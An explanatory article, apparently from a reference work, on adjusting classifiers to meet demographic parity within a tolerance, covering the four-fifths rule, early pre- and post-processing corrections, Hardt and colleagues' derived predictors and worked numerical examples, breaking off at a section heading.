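# Adjusting a classifier to demographic parity within a tolerance: methods and theory

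## What a parity gap is, and what adjusting a classifier means

A classifier is a rule that gives each case one label from a fixed set. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay, and employers use them to sort job applications. Developers usually build a classifier with machine learning, by fitting a model to past cases with known outcomes and then using it to label new ones. When the cases are people, the model often gives the favourable label to one sex, ethnic group or age group at a higher rate than to another.

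The field of algorithmic fairness studies how to measure and reduce such differences. One family of methods leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its outputs until the groups' rates of favourable decisions differ by no more than a chosen amount. This adjustment usually reduces accuracy. Much of the theory concerns which adjustment loses the least accuracy, and how fast the loss grows as the permitted difference shrinks.

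The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that divides people into groups. Most of the mathematics is for an attribute with two values, s = 1 and s = −1, where π₁ and π₋₁ are the two groups' shares of the population.

### From scores to decisions

A classifier typically works in two steps. The model first computes a score, which estimates the probability that each label is the true one, given a person's features. A decision rule then turns the score into a label. With two labels, 1 for the favourable decision and 0 for the unfavourable one, the score can be a single number p, the estimated probability of label 1, because label 0 has probability 1 − p. The rule is then a threshold t. A bank, for example, lends to applicants whose score is at least t and turns down the rest. American lenders apply such cut-offs to FICO credit scores, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*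 (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses as a case study.

If a person's score p is the true probability of a positive label, accepting them is a mistake with probability 1 − p and rejecting them is a mistake with probability p. The rule with the fewest expected errors, called the Bayes classifier, therefore accepts whenever p exceeds 1/2. With K labels it picks the most probable one, g*(x, s) = arg max_k p_k(x, s), where p_k(x, s) is the true probability of label k for a person with features x in group s. A lender who loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan would want a threshold above 1/2, but many results on parity count both mistakes equally. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so real classifiers approximate the Bayes classifier using estimated scores.

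A made-up population shows how a single threshold can produce unequal acceptance rates. The population has two groups of equal size. Scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group 1 and between 0 and 0.8 in group −1. Each score is the true probability that a person's label is 1, so 60% of group 1 and 40% of group −1 have that label. The Bayes classifier accepts everyone with a score above 1/2, which is 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group −1. It misclassifies 28.75% of each group. It treats everybody with the same score identically, so the difference in acceptance comes entirely from how the scores are distributed in the two groups.

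### Demographic parity and the tolerance

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity or independence, is the requirement that each decision come at the same rate in every group, whatever the true labels. The parity gap measures how far a classifier g falls short of it. For two labels and two groups it is

|P(g = 1 | s = 1) − P(g = 1 | s = −1)|,

which comes to 0.25 for the Bayes classifier in the uniform-score population. Exact parity means a gap of zero. Since exact parity can be expensive, the user of a classifier may settle for a gap no larger than some tolerance ε, and a classifier that stays within it is ε-fair. The Bayes classifier above is ε-fair for every ε of 0.25 or more and for none below. The idea of a permitted amount of slack is old by the standards of the field: Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, already defined parity "up to bias"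 ε.

With more than two labels the groups can differ in several rates at once, and someone has to decide how to combine the differences. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, take the largest:

U(g) = max over k = 1, …, K of |P(g = k | s = 1) − P(g = k | s = −1)|.

For two labels this is the same number as before, because a group that is accepted more often is rejected less often by the same amount. Denis and colleagues mention the sum over labels as an alternative but prefer the maximum because it simplifies evaluation in experiments.

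The choice of measure matters when labels are grouped. Suppose a hiring tool rates candidates from one to five stars. Men are 5 percentage points more likely than women to get four stars and 5 points more likely to get five, while women are 5 points more likely to get one star and 5 points more likely to get two. The largest difference on any single label is 0.05, but if the employer interviews everyone with four stars or more, the share of men who get an interview exceeds the share of women by 10 points. Dwork and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across labels. It equals 0.10 here, and no group of labels can show a larger difference. A tolerance on the maximum limits the difference only for each label separately, so an employer who plans to group labels should set a lower tolerance or use the total variation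 distance instead.

The definition also covers attributes with more than two values. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) takes the maximum over all pairs of groups and all labels. *Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of their work, also derives the best classifier for more than two groups.

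The mathematics does not determine the value of ε. Denis and colleagues concede that the chosen level "has no convincing interpretation", and users rely on conventions. One is 0.1, which Narla (2026) adopts in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* while stressing that it is a research convention, not a legal standard. Another is 0.2, loosely borrowed from the American four-fifths rule for hiring, although that rule compares the groups' rates as a ratio, not a difference.

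The gap is a property of a whole population, but an auditor has only a sample. Suppose a classifier accepts exactly half of each group, and an auditor checks 100 people from each. In roughly 18% of such audits, the observed gap will be 0.1 or more, although the true gap is zero. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore objects to the standard practice of computing one number and comparing it with a fixed cut-off. He argues that this raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones, and he proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size.

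### Equal decisions and equal errors

Parity ignores whether the decisions are right. Two rival criteria, both from Hardt and colleagues, compare error rates instead. Equal opportunity asks that people whose true label is 1 have the same chance of acceptance in every group; in lending, that applicants who would repay are equally likely to get the loan. Equalised odds adds the same condition for people whose true label is 0. In the uniform-score population the Bayes classifier meets none of the three criteria:

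| Share accepted at threshold 1/2 | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Of everyone | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Of those with true label 1 | 78.1% | 60.9% |
| Of those with true label 0 | 39.1% | 21.9% |

Demographic parity would equalise the top row, equal opportunity the middle row, and equalised odds the middle and bottom rows together.

These aims pull against each other whenever the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the shares b₁ and b₋₁ of people whose true label is 1. A group's acceptance rate is b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR, where TPR (the true positive rate) is the share accepted among people with label 1 and FPR (the false positive rate) the share accepted among people with label 0. If equalised odds holds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, and subtracting one acceptance rate from the other leaves

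parity gap = |b₁ − b₋₁| · |TPR − FPR|.

Under equalised odds, the parity gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the classifier accepts people who deserve it and people who do not at the same rate. In the uniform-score population, a perfect predictor, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, satisfies equalised odds but has a parity gap of 0.2.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion graphically. They give an invented mortgage portfolio in which a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young ones repay on time. One rule that meets both statistical parity and equalized odds shortlists 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each age group, so it is no better than a lottery at identifying who will repay.

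Checking parity requires only the decisions and the groups, whereas checking equalised odds also requires reliable true labels. A bank lacks some of these labels because it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues say this difference is why so many legal and professional frameworks rely on parity, and they urge users to look at the base rates before enforcing it.

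Some people may want parity because they believe the groups differ in the data only because of unjust social conditions or faulty measurement. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) find this justification natural but not valid in every case. Others reject parity because, as Dwork and colleagues showed, an organisation can meet it while choosing well in one group and carelessly in the other. Hardt and colleagues add that parity rules out even a perfect prediction when the true outcomes differ between groups.

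### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

A developer who has chosen parity can intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data to weaken the link between group and outcome, for instance by giving some past cases more weight than others. In-processing changes the training. The developer may add a constraint on the parity gap to the training objective, or train a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's prediction and penalise the first model whenever the second is correct. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it.

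Researchers use post-processing less often than in-processing or pre-processing. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing. Some used more than one.

Adjusting a classifier after training is attractive in practice because the other two approaches require control of the training, which, as Narla points out, the user of a model often lacks. A vendor may retrain on its own schedule, or an online service may return only predictions. Large commercial language models are an extreme case. Xian and colleagues note that the makers of these models release neither the weights nor the internal representations, so a user who turns one into a classifier has only the output text and, at best, the probabilities the model attaches to it. Their method obtains the probability of each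 label from the model and trains a small fair classifier on those numbers, with the large model frozen. Even an organisation that owns its model may not want to revisit a long and costly training process, and Hardt and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid that. The adjustment is also easy to redo, because if a regulator or a manager changes the tolerance, the organisation can recompute the adjustment and keep the model.

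Hardt and colleagues define adjusting a classifier as making a new decision that can depend only on the score, the group and chance. Chance is useful, for example, when many people share a score. If a fifth of a group has a score of exactly 0.5, moving the threshold past that value changes the group's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. The only way to get a rate in between is to accept some of those people at random, with set probabilities. A rule that does this is called a randomised classifier.

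A group-aware rule uses group membership to make decisions, and a group-blind rule does not. Group-blindness alone does not ensure parity, because other features often reveal the group. Hardt and colleagues call such features redundant encodings.

To set the adjustment, the developer needs data that was not used in training. For parity, this calibration sample does not need labels. The gap depends only on decisions and groups, and the developer can estimate the errors from the scores, since accepting a person with score p is wrong with probability 1 − p. Denis and colleagues therefore use labelled data to train the scores and unlabelled data to tune the parity. With this procedure, bad scores mainly reduce accuracy, and the guarantee on the gap holds for any distribution of the data.

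Of the adjustments that bring a classifier within a tolerance ε, the best one makes the fewest errors. The accuracy-parity curve plots that least error against ε. For the uniform-score population, the curve is flat at 28.75% for every ε of 0.25 or more, because the Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance. As ε falls below 0.25, the error rises, and raising the threshold for group 1 while lowering it for group −1 adds the least error. The steepness of the curve at a given ε is the multiplier, the reduction in error per unit of extra tolerance. For example, a multiplier of 0.1 means that widening the tolerance by one percentage point prevents about one error in every thousand decisions.

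## 1978 to 2015: the four-fifths rule and the first corrections

American employment law had a numerical limit on unequal selection rates decades before computer scientists wrote tolerances into classifiers. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that a hiring requirement can be illegal under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, even if the employer has no intent to discriminate. This applies when the requirement screens out one group disproportionately and has no significant relation to the job, which lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule.

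### What the rule compares, and what follows from failing it

An employer computes the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group, meaning the share of the group's applicants who get the job, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants get the job, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. A rate of 48% for women would have met it. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

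Failing the rule was not itself a violation. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counted as discrimination unless the employer had validated it, for instance by showing that test scores predict job performance. Validation took a lot of work. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's in-house legal advisers, counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a validation study of that kind.

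In court, a low ratio of selection rates helps the plaintiff only with the first step, showing that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, because they allow liability without regard to likely intent and so push employers towards race-based decisions. The opinion doesn't mention the four-fifths rule, but under its reading an employer whose practice fails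 the rule need only show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, published by the human-resources association SHRM on 9 December 2026. *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026), from TrustList, a smaller news site, reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December.

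The ratio still has some legal relevance. The June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The National Law Review reported that, before the vote, the EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and that the EEOC's agenda projected an effective date of January 2027. The Labor Department's own copy, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still part of its regulations in June 2026. However, the rule never bound judges. The EEOC (2026) says its power to make binding rules under Title VII is limited to procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

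New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio as the four-fifths rule without the 0.8 cut-off. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year. For each category of sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected category and reports the result as an "impact ratio". If the tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of people in the category who score above the median. A ratio below 0.8 triggers no specific duty under the law.

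### A ratio is not a gap

Write r₁ for the higher of two selection rates and r₋₁ for the lower. The four-fifths rule requires r₋₁ ≥ 0.8·r₁, which means that

r₁ − r₋₁ ≤ 0.2·r₁ ≤ 0.2.

So an employer that passes the rule has a parity gap of at most 0.2. The converse fails. Rates of 30% and 10% have a gap of exactly 0.2, but the ratio is one third, far below four-fifths. Denis and colleagues equate the rule with a tolerance of 0.2, and this is a mistake, because a 0.2-fair classifier can break the rule by a wide margin. The gap that the rule permits shrinks with the highest rate:

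| Highest group's rate | Lowest rate that passes | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.02 |

Even the stricter convention of ε = 0.1 ensures compliance with the four-fifths rule only when the highest group selection rate is at least 50%, and most hiring is more selective than that.

The mismatch appears in the Adult dataset, the field's most familiar test data. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using data from the 1994 US census, and about 30% of the men and 11% of the women do. A perfect predictor would therefore meet a tolerance of 0.2 on the difference between the two rates but fail the four-fifths rule, because their ratio is about 0.36.

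The two standards also add different amounts of error in the uniform-score population from the previous section, where the Bayes classifier accepts 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group −1. Thresholds of 0.52 for group 1 and 0.48 for group −1 bring the acceptance rates to 60% and 40%. The gap is then 0.2, which meets the tolerance, and the error rises only from 28.75% to 28.80%. But the ratio of the rates is two thirds, which fails the four-fifths rule. The thresholds that reach four-fifths with the least error are about 0.549 and 0.439. They give rates of 56.4% and 45.1% and an error of 29.13%, so passing the rule adds between seven and eight times as many errors as meeting the tolerance.

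The ratio also depends on which decision one counts. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the approval ratio is 0.96, well above the four-fifths threshold, yet the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's. The difference between the groups' rates is 0.04 for both approvals and rejections. This symmetry is convenient with two labels, and with many labels it saves the user from deciding which are favourable. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), a study of the rule's arithmetic, describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

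The ratio is still not hard to impose. The condition r₋₁ − 0.8·r₁ ≥ 0 is linear in the two rates, just as a limit on the gap is, so a method built for one usually adapts to the other. But limiting the gap to ε = 0.2 doesn't guarantee that an organisation complies with the rule.

### Balancing the training data

The first computer scientists to work on the problem mostly measured the difference in rates, not the ratio. In *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) were concerned that past decisions were biased and that a classifier trained on them would copy the bias. They proposed two ways to alter the training data to make label and group statistically independent.

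"Massaging" changes labels in the training data. A preliminary model ranks the cases by their probability of a positive label. The algorithm then relabels the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group as positive and an equal number of the lowest-ranked positives in the favoured group as negative. It stops when the two groups have the same share of positives. If each group in the uniform-score population had 1,000 people, with 600 positives in the favoured group and 400 in the disadvantaged group, the algorithm would change 100 labels in each group.

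"Reweighing" leaves the labels alone and gives each case the weight

w(s, y) = P(s)·P(y) / P(s, y),

the frequency that its combination of group and label would have under independence, divided by the frequency it actually has. In the same population a positive in group 1 gets 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83, and a positive in group −1 gets 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The weights for negatives are the other way round. Suppose a classifier fits the weighted data perfectly and may see the group. It will accept members of group 1 with a true score above 0.6 and members of group −1 above 0.4. Half of each group gets in, so the gap closes completely, at an error of 30%.

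That success depends largely on the choice of example, because balanced labels do not guarantee balanced decisions. Suppose that 40% of each group repays its loans, so that every weight equals 1 and reweighing changes nothing. In group 1 the features carry no information and everybody scores 0.4. In group −1 half the people score 0.7 and half score 0.1. With a threshold of 1/2, the classifier accepts nobody from group 1 and half of group −1, for a parity gap of 0.5. Massaging would change nothing either. Both methods act on the labels, but the gap also depends on how well the features separate people within each group. Neither method has a setting that corresponds to ε, and a developer has to train the model to find out what the gap is.

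### Altering a naive Bayes classifier

Calders and Verwer (2010) moved the correction into the model itself, in *Three Naive Bayes Approaches for Discrimination-Free Classification*. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats features as independent of one another once the label is known. In their version, the odds of a positive label for a person in group s with features a₁, …, aₙ are

[P(1 | s) / P(0 | s)] × [P(a₁ | 1) / P(a₁ | 0)] × … × [P(aₙ | 1) / P(aₙ | 0)].

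Only the first factor contains the group. The algorithm classifies the training data, measures the gap, and adjusts the counts used to estimate that factor. If the model assigns fewer positive labels than the data contain, the algorithm raises the count of positives in the disadvantaged group. Otherwise it lowers the count in the favoured group. It repeats these steps until the gap on the training data disappears. Alternating between the two adjustments keeps the total number of positive decisions roughly constant.

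Changing the first factor multiplies the odds of everybody in a group by the same number. This has the same effect as moving that group's threshold, so the altered model is in effect an early group-specific threshold rule, although the paper presents it as a change to the model. (The other two approaches train a separate model for each group, and add a hidden variable for the label a person would have had without discrimination.)

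The user can stop the loop at any chosen gap, which works roughly like a tolerance. But the loop checks the gap only on the training data, and there is no bound on the gap among new applicants. There is also no argument that the procedure loses as little accuracy as possible. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice when features overlap, as income and home value do, and this pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. As a result, the decisions that change may not be the ones that are least certain given the data.

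### Flipping decisions near the boundary

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012), in *Decision Theory for Discrimination-Aware Classification*, worked directly on the decisions of a finished model. They borrowed the idea of a reject option, under which a classifier declines to decide cases it finds too uncertain. Their rule decides those cases by group:

1. Choose a number θ between 0.5 and 1.
2. If a person's score p is above θ or below 1 − θ, keep the ordinary decision.
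3. If p lies between 1 − θ and θ, accept the person if they belong to the disadvantaged group and reject them if they belong to the favoured one.

This is the same as using a threshold of θ for the favoured group and 1 − θ for the other. It is sensible to change decisions in the uncertain band because reversing the best decision for a person with score p adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.2 at p = 0.6 and 0.8 at p = 0.9. In the uniform-score population, θ = 0.56 reduces the gap to 0.1, θ = 0.6 closes it, and θ = 0.65 opens a gap of 0.125 in the other direction.

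This post-processing method works with any model that produces probabilities. It needs each person's group at the time of decision, and since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex. The paper tunes θ on data and proves nothing about the gap on new cases. Because the rule never decides at random, ties in the scores can make a small tolerance impossible to meet.

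Another weakness is that the band is symmetric, which in general minimizes error only when the groups are equally large. Suppose group 1 made up 80% of the uniform-score population. The reject-option rule would still use thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 to reach parity, with an error of 30%. Thresholds of 0.54 and 0.34 also give parity, but with an error of 29.55%, because they move the smaller group's threshold further than the larger group's.

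### Repairing the scores

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues took the four-fifths rule as their target in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). They first asked whether a dataset could lead any classifier to fail the rule, and tested this by trying to predict the group from the other features.

Suppose a classifier accepts a share α of the favoured group and a share β of the disadvantaged group. We can use it to predict group membership by guessing "favoured" for everyone it accepts and "disadvantaged" for everyone it rejects. This guess is wrong for a share β of the disadvantaged group and 1 − α of the favoured group, so its balanced error rate, the average of the two, is (1 + β − α)/2. If the classifier fails the four-fifths rule, α is more than 1.25β, so the balanced error rate is below 1/2 − β/8. The contrapositive gives a certificate. If nobody can predict the group from the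 features with a balanced error rate below 1/2 − β/8, then no classifier that accepts a share β of the disadvantaged group can fail the rule.

For β = 0.4 the threshold is 0.45, and for β = 0.05 it is about 0.494, barely better than guessing. Selective employers can therefore be certified only if their data contain almost no information about group membership. Certification also requires that no good predictor of group membership exists, but an auditor can only report that the predictors they trained did badly.

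If the data fail the test, the repair replaces each person's value on a feature with the value at the same rank in a common distribution that lies between the groups' own. Someone at the 70th percentile of group −1 and someone at the 70th percentile of group 1 end up with the same value, and the order within each group does not change.

A full repair of a single score makes the two groups' distributions identical, so every threshold gives exact parity. In the uniform-score population, with the midpoint between the two groups as the common distribution, the repair lowers every score in group 1 by 0.1 and raises every score in group −1 by 0.1. A threshold of 1/2 then accepts half of each group. A partial repair moves each score only a fraction λ of the way. In this population it leaves a gap of 0.25·(1 − λ), so λ = 0.6 gives a gap of 0.1, but the relation depends on the shape of the distributions,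 and the paper gives no general formula from λ to ε. The method chooses the common distribution without considering the size of the errors.

The guarantee weakens further when the repair adjusts several features separately before training. Suppose two yes/no features each split both groups in half, but the two answers agree for everybody in group 1 and differ for everybody in group −1. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair doesn't change it. A classifier that accepts people whose answers agree will then accept all of group 1 and none of group −1.

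## 2016: randomised thresholds for each group

The corrections of 2009 to 2015 could narrow the gap between two groups, but none came with a proof that it did so with as few errors as possible. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues published a method with such a proof. It starts from a finished model and computes the best "derived predictor", their term for a rule that uses only the model's output, the group and chance. They designed it for equal opportunity and equalised odds, which compare error rates, and argued against demographic parity, but the same mathematics works for parity, with or without a tolerance.

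### Four probabilities

If the model gives each person only a yes or no and there are two groups, four numbers describe every derived predictor. For each group s, q(1, s) is the probability of accepting a person whom the model predicts positive, and q(0, s) is the probability of accepting one whom it predicts negative. Setting q(1, s) = 1 and q(0, s) = 0 in both groups leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

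Suppose two groups are the same size, and the model predicts positive for 50% of group 1 and 30% of group −1. In both groups, 70% of the predicted positives and 40% of the predicted negatives have a true label of 1. The base rates are then 55% and 49%, and the model misclassifies 36% of people overall.

A derived predictor changes each group's true and false positive rates to

new TPR = q(1, s)·TPR + q(0, s)·(1 − TPR),

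new FPR = q(1, s)·FPR + q(0, s)·(1 − FPR).

Plotted with the false positive rate on one axis and the true positive rate on the other, the pairs of rates that a group can reach form a quadrilateral. Rejecting everybody gives the corner (0, 0) and accepting everybody gives (1, 1). The model's own pair of rates is the third corner, and reversing all its predictions gives the fourth. Accepting people with probabilities between 0 and 1 gives the remaining points. In the example, the model's own corner is (0.33, 0.64) for group 1 and (0.18, 0.43) for group −1.

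Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so that pair must lie where the two polytopes overlap. The error and the conditions on the rates are both linear in the four probabilities, so finding the best rule is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The developer needs only the frequencies of the eight combinations of prediction, label and group, not the features.

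In the example, the best rule accepts a random 76% of group 1's predicted positives and none of its predicted negatives. In group −1, it accepts all the predicted positives and a random 9% of the predicted negatives. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.48 and a false positive rate of 0.25, and the error rises from 36% to 39.1%.

### Mixing two thresholds

A numerical score allows more choices than a yes-or-no prediction because each threshold gives a group one false positive rate and one true positive rate. As the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, this pair of rates moves along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

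A rule can also reach points off the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds for each person. If it uses each threshold half the time, its rates lie halfway between the two points on the curve. The points that such mixtures can reach form the convex hull of the curve, the smallest region without dents that contains it. Two thresholds are enough for any point worth reaching. The rule rejects everyone below the lower threshold, accepts everyone above the higher one, and accepts people in between with a fixed probability.

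For equalised odds, the chosen point must lie in both groups' hulls. At each false positive rate, the group whose scores predict less well limits the true positive rate for both groups. The rule then has to make worse decisions about the other group than that group's scores would allow, which it does by drawing at random.

Equalised odds can require randomisation because it imposes two equations, one for each error rate, and one threshold per group gives the developer only two numbers to choose. These equations usually have only isolated solutions, at the points where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves always meet at the two ends, where the rule rejects or accepts everybody, and they may not meet anywhere else. Equal opportunity imposes one equation, on the true positive rate. If the score varies continuously, each group has a threshold for every possible true positive rate, so the developer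 only has to pick the common rate with the lowest expected loss. Demographic parity also imposes one equation, on the acceptance rate, and needs no randomisation unless people tie at the threshold. Later theory also has to handle such ties.

Equalised odds can sometimes be achieved without randomisation. In the uniform-score population of the earlier sections, the two groups' ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of 0.293 and a true positive rate of 0.707. Thresholds of 0.567 for group 1 and 0.433 for group −1 reach that point. It has the lowest error possible under equalised odds, 29.3%, compared with 30% under exact demographic parity.

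### The score and the group are enough

A derived predictor uses no information about a person except the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that adding the person's other features cannot improve the best such predictor if the score is the Bayes score, meaning the true probability of a positive label given everything known about the person. Their Proposition 5.2 covers every "oblivious" criterion, one that depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group. For any such criterion and any loss function, some optimal rule uses only the Bayes score, the group and chance.

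The proof turns an arbitrary rule into one of this kind without making it worse:

1. Take any rule f that meets the criterion, however it uses the features.
2. When a person with Bayes score p in group s arrives, draw someone at random from the people in group s who also have score p. Give the new arrival the decision that f gives to the person drawn.
3. The new rule uses only p, s and chance, and it accepts the same share of people with that score and group as f does.
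4. Everyone with score p has the same probability of a positive label, so within that set f cannot have picked out the true positives any better than the random draw does.
5. Prediction, label and group therefore have the same joint distribution under both rules. The new rule meets the criterion and has the same expected cost.

Demographic parity and the condition that the parity gap is at most ε, for any ε, are both oblivious because they depend only on predictions and groups. The best ε-fair classifier therefore needs only the Bayes score and the group, although Hardt and colleagues do not develop this case.

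The proposition does not specify how the rule should use the score. For demographic parity, the best rule accepts people in each group from the highest score down to a threshold, and draws at random only among those who tie at the threshold. Suppose instead that a rule accepts a person with a score of 0.4 and rejects another in the same group with a score of 0.6. The expected number of errors on the two is 1.2. Swapping the decisions reduces it to 0.8 without changing the group's acceptance rate.

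Real models only estimate the Bayes score. Hardt and colleagues bound the extra loss this causes under equal opportunity and equalised odds. The bound depends on d, the largest difference, over all thresholds, groups and labels, between the share of people whose estimated score is above the threshold and the share whose true score is. The adjusted rule's loss is at most 2√2·d higher than that of the best possible rule. If d = 0.02 and each mistake has a loss of 1, the error rate can be up to 5.7 percentage points higher. The guarantee is weak for a poor model, and *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues, 2017) shows that correcting such a model after training can be highly suboptimal.

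### A linear programme with a tolerance

To adapt the linear programme to parity, keep the four unknowns and replace the conditions on error rates with a limit on the gap. Write a_s for the share of group s that the model predicts positive, and h_s and l_s for the probability of a true label of 1 among its predicted positives and predicted negatives. The group's acceptance rate is

r_s = a_s·q(1, s) + (1 − a_s)·q(0, s),

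and the tolerance adds two linear conditions,

−ε ≤ r₁ − r₋₁ ≤ ε.

Accepting a person whose label is positive with probability h, instead of rejecting them, changes the expected error by 1 − 2h. The error to minimise is therefore the overall base rate plus

Σ_s π_s·[a_s·(1 − 2h_s)·q(1, s) + (1 − a_s)·(1 − 2l_s)·q(0, s)].

In the example, the unadjusted acceptance rates are 50% and 30%, so the gap is 0.2. Suppose ε = 0.1. A rule without randomisation can accept none of a group, all of it, only its predicted positives or only its predicted negatives. The possible acceptance rates are therefore 0, 50% and 100% for group 1, and 0, 30%, 70% and 100% for group −1. The two groups' rates are within 0.1 of each other only if the rule rejects everybody, which is wrong for 52% of people, or accepts everybody, which is wrong for 48%.

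Randomisation avoids this choice. Accepting a predicted negative adds 0.2 expected errors, because the chance of a mistake rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Rejecting a predicted positive adds 0.4. The linear programme therefore accepts one in seven of group −1's predicted negatives at random. The group's acceptance rate rises to 40%, and the error rises only from 36% to 37%.

| Condition | Group 1, predicted positive | Group −1, predicted negative | Parity gap | Error |
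|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept all | accept none | 0.20 | 36.0% |
| Parity within 0.1 | accept all | accept 14% | 0.10 | 37.0% |
| Exact parity | accept all | accept 29% | 0 | 38.0% |
| Equal opportunity | accept all | accept 36% | 0.05 | 38.5% |
| Equalised odds | accept 76% | accept 9% | 0.01 | 39.1% |

Every rule in the table accepts all of group −1's predicted positives and none of group 1's predicted negatives. As ε falls from 0.2 to zero, each reduction of 0.01 raises the error by 0.1 percentage points, so the multiplier is 0.1 throughout. Equal opportunity also needs random draws here, because the score has only two values. It raises group −1's acceptance rate to 55%, above group 1's, because more than half of the people in group −1 who deserve acceptance are predicted negatives.

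The draws mean that two people in the same group with the same prediction can get different decisions.

For years, users of the method mostly imposed exact equality. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) attribute this mainly to software, because a simple search finds the exact solution but popular packages had no efficient way to allow a tolerance. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear programme for equalised odds within a chosen tolerance and released it as a Python package, error-parity.

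### The price of each criterion in credit scoring

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which they treated as FICO scores. The scores range from 300 to 850. The groups were Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

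Lenders often require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan. At that score about 18% of people default on some account, so the study assumes a lender that breaks even at 18%. Lending to a defaulter then costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as turning down someone who would have repaid. The study compares five ways of setting the thresholds:

| Rule | What it equalises across groups | Share of maximum profit |
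|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | the default risk at the threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | the threshold itself | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | the share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | the shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | the share of everyone who qualifies | 69.8% |

Demographic parity costs the lender more than four times as much profit as equal opportunity. Under the race-blind and maximum-profit rules, black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify for loans than people in other groups who would not have defaulted. Under parity, they found it easier. Equalised odds is expensive because the scores predict default best for the white group, but the lender has to classify everybody as poorly as the group whose defaults are hardest to predict.

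The order of the last three rows depends on the data. In the two-group example above, exact parity costs less than the other two because the base rates are close, at 55% and 49%. The profits are calculated from the score distributions and an assumed cost ratio, not taken from a lender's accounts.

The study tested only exact constraints, so it does not show how much profit a lender would lose under a tolerance, but its results imply an upper limit. If a lender applied the maximum-profit rule to a random half of applicants and the parity rule to the other half, the largest gap between groups would be at most half its original size, and the lender would lose about 15% of its profit instead of 30%. The best rule with that tolerance would therefore lose no more than about 15%.

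### Two objections to parity

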